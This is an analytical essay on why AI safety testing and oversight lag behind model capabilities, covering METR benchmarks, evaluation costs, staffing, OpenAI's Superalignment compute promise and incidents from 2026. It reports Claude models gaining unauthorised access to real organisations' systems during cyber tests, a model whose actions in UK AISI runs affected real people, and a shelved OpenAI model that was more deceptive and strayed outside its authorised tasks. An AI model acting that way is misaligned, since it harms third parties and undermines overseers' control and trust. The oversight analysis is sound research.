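|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked delay | After a shortage shows, even if starting earlier was cheap | A failed test or an incident | Software that schedules the work |
| Competition | After a release, when engineers are free | A safe lead, or a rule that also binds rivals | Liability or a shared rule |
| Deliberate waiting | At a date or trigger chosen in advance | Better models or better knowledge | News that progress is faster |
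| Wrong forecast | On a schedule that suits slower progress | The forecast, and later a surprise | Better forecasts, or faster test-building |

### Tests that models outgrew

METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, which made its estimates more precise, but only briefly. METR reported that the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate with the old tasks to 2.3 times with the new ones. Three weeks later METR added Claude Opus 4.6, and the upper end for that model was at least five times the central estimate.

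METR took into account that tests take time to build. In its progress report for autumn 2025, it planned to build tools for measuring dangerous capabilities as they advanced. In January it was already working on more long tasks to avoid running out of them.

A wrong forecast better explains the shortage of hard tasks. In March 2025, METR's data showed time horizons doubling about every seven months, and the best model could do tasks that take people about an hour. At that rate, the best model in February 2026 would have had a time horizon of about three hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval that started above five. An evaluator who planned for a three-hour model and added a generous margin could still have run out of hard tasks.

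METR is also a useful comparison because it is a nonprofit that sells no models. It competes with AI companies for staff, but it gains no customers by postponing a test. Since METR ran short of tests at the same time as Anthropic, commercial rivalry isn't needed to explain such a shortage. Rivalry may still have contributed at Anthropic, which has far more money and could have built more tests than METR did.

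In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The same page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published time horizon. METR said that it had limited capacity and that a single evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. The test runs should take about a day, but software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people have to check whether the model cheated, so METR was short of staff time as well as hard tasks.

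### What new tests cost

New tests are cheap by a large developer's standards. Timing people on fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and cost $960,000 at an assumed $300 an hour. Twenty people could finish in four weeks. Most of a ten-month lead time probably goes on inventing, building and checking the tasks and finding people who can do them, and money alone won't shorten that work much.

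The November update restored some of what METR had lost. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the longest will reach about 185 hours in another ten months. Timing two people on each of fifty tasks that long would cost about $5.6 million, and each attempt would take more than four and a half working weeks. Hiring more people to work at once wouldn't shorten each attempt, so human timing will take up more and more of the lead time if METR keeps measuring it this way.

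The update also added open-ended tasks, which are harder to score. In one of them, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Such tasks can show weaknesses that coding tests miss, but they often need human judges, so they are unlikely to make testing faster.

Planners also have to allow for error in the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a model could then outgrow a test more than four months earlier or later than estimated. To be safe, a careful manager would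 have to start that much earlier.

METR took about as long to replace another method, its controlled trials of how much AI speeds up programmers. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published nine months after METR had called those trials unreliable, describes a pilot of an alternative in which everyone works on the same task with a randomly assigned AI model. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speedup.

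Nobody in the pilot had to give up AI, which removes one problem with the old trials. But the pilot compares two AI models, so it can't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it, and it only partly replaces those trials.

### Judgements that still rely on the developer

Anthropic's survey of 16 staff in February could have been a stopgap while the company built harder tests. By the autumn, outside evaluators were doing more of the testing, though they still relied partly on information from Anthropic. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one programming task, a questionnaire Anthropic filled in and an interview with one Anthropic researcher.

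METR then got much more access for a wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Competition can therefore limit outside oversight even when a developer cooperates, because readers can't check the redacted evidence.

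METR concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

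An error of that size matters over a nine-month lead time. A manager who planned for 1.3 times the old pace would expect models to advance by almost 12 months' worth of progress at the old rate before a test was ready. If the pace were actually twice the old one, they would advance by 18 months' worth. The test could then be too easy by the time it was ready, even if the manager had estimated the lead time correctly.

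### Job openings and headcounts

Public data on staffing is much less informative. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, counted job openings in March 2026. Over the previous year, the share of openings in sales and related work had grown from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

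The analysis gave no separate figure for safety, so it doesn't show that the companies were putting sales before safety. The number of research openings can also grow while their share falls. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, roughly 50 of them in research. A company with 300 openings a year earlier, 10% of them in research, would have had only 30 research openings.

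Denain and Hutcheson warned that job openings don't measure current staff. A team with 20 openings may be large and growing, or it may not exist yet, and one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. But openings are more useful than headcounts for studying timing, because they show roughly when a company tries to add staff rather than when the staff arrive. Monthly counts of openings for evaluators over several years would therefore be more useful here than any total.

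In July 2026, Axios' *Help wanted* counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse of its models, with specialties ranging from explosives and nuclear weapons to financial scams. Salaries were in the mid to upper $200,000s, so filling all the jobs would cost around $9 million a year in pay. The company said it regularly hires such experts to test models before release and that hundreds of its employees are dedicated to safety.

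Anthropic's hundreds of safety staff can't be compared with the roughly 25 people on OpenAI's former Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. Anthropic's number may include analysts who enforce its rules on users, which is useful but different work. A company can also increase its reported safety headcount by relabelling security or customer protection teams.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

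OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023, promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years," and disbanded it less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received close to that amount. They said managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

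According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* later reported that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware. Whether this broke the promise in the first year depends on how one reads the promise. One of Kahn's sources said the team was never told whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

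Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, and the team received one or two of them in its first year. The team should have received 20 units that year under the first reading and five under the second, so it was far short under either, but it was on schedule under the third.

The third reading would mean that OpenAI was deliberately waiting, but it didn't act as if it were preparing for a surge in year four. It broke up the team that would have used the computing power and moved its members to other work. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman said that OpenAI would put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. That could be a reason to wait, but they gave it only after the team was gone.

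A failure to account for delay is also a poor explanation, because OpenAI announced a four-year safety effort well before it had any AI smarter than people. Competition is a better explanation. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team behind the effort, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power.

Internal politics may have mattered too. Sources told Kahn that the team lost its only influential advocate when its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, stopped working at the company after voting to fire Altman in November 2023. Most said the shortage then got worse, though one said it had existed from the start. All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and former insiders may have had grievances. But the sources agreed on the main point, and Leike backed it publicly.

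### What came before each increase

The order of events should differ depending on whether competition, an incident or a forecast prompted an increase in evaluation or oversight effort. The next table lists such increases, including some by outside evaluators, with the most likely trigger for each.

| Date | What increased | What came before it | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI founded the Superalignment team | Concern about future AI smarter than people | Forecast |
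| January 2026 | METR enlarged its task set | Models were nearing the limits of the old set | Forecast |
| February 2026 | Anthropic prioritised harder cybersecurity tests | Opus 4.6 had outgrown the old tests | Shortfall |
| February 2026 | Anthropic began automating attacks on its own safeguards | It expected more sophisticated attackers | Forecast |
| May 2026 | OpenAI published a second safety framework | New laws in California and the EU | Rule |
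| August–September 2026 | Anthropic widened a search of its test transcripts | It had found another break-in by Claude | Incident |
| By October 2026 | The UK AI Security Institute ended routine internet access in cyber tests | A model had affected real people and organisations | Probably incident |
| November 2026 | METR released much longer tasks | The January set had become too easy | Shortfall it had foreseen |
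| November 2026 | METR piloted a new way to measure speedup | Its old trials had become unreliable | Shortfall |
| November 2026 | Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models | Safety measures needed time to keep up | Unclear |

Three of the ten increases followed a forecast, and five followed a shortfall or an incident. We can't generalize these proportions to all safety spending, because companies are more likely to explain themselves publicly after an incident than after an ordinary round of hiring. Most of the dates are also announcement dates. For example, METR was working on the November tasks long before the date in the table.

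None of the increases followed a rival's move, but that is weak evidence against competition as a cause of late spending. Competition would likely lead a developer to postpone or shorten its tests after a rival's release, and companies have little reason to announce that. The clearest public signs of this pressure are the clauses about rivals that developers added to their safety frameworks.

The May entry shows that a rule changed what OpenAI published, but not whether OpenAI hired more evaluators or started any test earlier. A company can write a new document about work it already does.

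### Break-ins that went unnoticed

The incidents in the summer of 2026 are the best evidence of late oversight. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. In each case, an outside partner had built a cybersecurity test and told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet.

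Anthropic found the first three break-ins after searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while collecting material for METR. Those transcripts showed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January, so oversight was about seven months late.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software first flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic published the results on 9 September, less than six weeks after the fourth case was discovered.

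The search took only weeks, so its lead time can't explain a seven-month delay. Staff saw no need to look for break-ins because they believed the tests had no internet access. In the beer game, the equivalent mistake would be miscounting the beer in stock rather than forgetting what is on order. A routine check of whether test environments were sealed might have helped, but a reminder about lead times wouldn't have.

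The search also shows why some developers might want to wait. At ten minutes per transcript, one person working full-time would need more than 700 years to review all 9.2 million. Claude made a late search practical. But Anthropic started it in response to an incident rather than on a planned date, and waiting did not help the organisations whose systems Claude had already entered.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access deliberately rather than through a configuration error. The institute had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute has no product to sell, so this is another case of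 inadequate oversight without commercial rivalry, though its testers did have to keep up with companies' releases.

The Senate also held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, where METR's president testified on 30 September. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) discusses a further incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and how to anticipate later incidents. The hearing came after the attacks, but the lessons could still lead to rules that make developers prepare earlier.

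Anthropic's 32 openings in July are less clearly connected to the break-ins. The jobs were for specialists in how people use AI to cause harm, whereas in the break-ins a model went beyond its test without anyone asking it to attack a real organisation. Counting these jobs as a response would make Anthropic's hiring look more reactive than the evidence shows.

### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI has not always put speed first. It shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying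 within the tasks it was authorised to do.

At least some of OpenAI's tests were therefore ready before the release and strict enough to stop it. This counts against the idea that developers are late with everything. But those tests may not have been ready when OpenAI's staff first used the model, which is the deadline for oversight inside the company.

Shelving the model can also fit the competition explanation, because customers would soon notice a model that lies or does things they haven't authorised, and OpenAI could have lost business by releasing it. Competition should therefore make developers test for such faults on time. Shelving a model for a danger that customers would never notice would be stronger evidence against this explanation.

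Some organisations, including the Superalignment team and METR, also started years before a need was obvious. METR built its first software for running AI agents on tests in 2023, when by its later estimate GPT-4 could do tasks of only about four minutes. These early starts are hard to explain if people who work on AI safety generally wait for a problem to appear. The Superalignment team's main trouble came after it started.

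### Safety that depends on what models can't do

Anthropic's models may have been safe enough in 2026 even though its oversight was inadequate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that models with harmful aims of their own posed a low risk of catastrophe. One of its main claims was that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could use without being noticed. It also acknowledged that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

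In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their METR review was fairly lightweight and relied on the internal version of the report, so a deeper investigation could have changed their view in either direction.

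This assessment doesn't prove that safeguards were late for the models Anthropic had in July. If those models weren't capable of causing a catastrophe, stronger safeguards weren't yet needed to prevent one. But each improvement in the models makes their limited capability less of a protection, so the safeguards that will replace it should already be in development. The public evidence covers only a few items in Anthropic's supply line, too few to settle whether they were.

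A second review points to a possible delay of almost four months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold.

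Anthropic finished its automated system for attacking its own safeguards on 6 October, ahead of its own target date. But if the models had really crossed the threshold by 15 July, and better internal testing was due at that point, the system was almost 12 weeks late. It would have been late because AI progressed faster than the plan assumed, not because the work overran.

### Which explanations fit

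A wrong forecast is the explanation that best fits the record on tests of what models can do. METR and Anthropic both warned in advance that they were running out of tests, and METR ran out even though it had no commercial reason to wait. Progress also surprised people whose job is to measure it.

Those warnings don't completely rule out that Anthropic overlooked a delay. Some beer game players knew there was a delay and still ignored it when placing orders. Anthropic might similarly have known that its tests were close to useless without working out when to start developing replacements. To settle this, we would need to know when it began work on the harder cybersecurity tests it announced in February, and when its managers expected them to be ready.

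Competition best explains cases where a company had the resources and chose to use them elsewhere, as OpenAI apparently did with the computing power it had promised. It also explains why Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's readers. Deliberate waiting has the least direct support, because none of the late increases followed a published plan to start on a certain date or when models reached a certain ability. Companies may have such plans, though, and would have reasons to keep them secret.

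The break-ins do not fit any of the three main explanations very well. Nobody had decided to wait, and the missing check would have been quick, but people wrongly believed the test environments were sealed.

Most of the detailed evidence concerns Anthropic, which publishes more about its failures than many developers and gave METR unusual access. A company that searched fewer transcripts would have found fewer incidents, and its record would look better. The evidence therefore can't show whether Anthropic acted later than its rivals, or whether developers that publish less overlooked delays more often.
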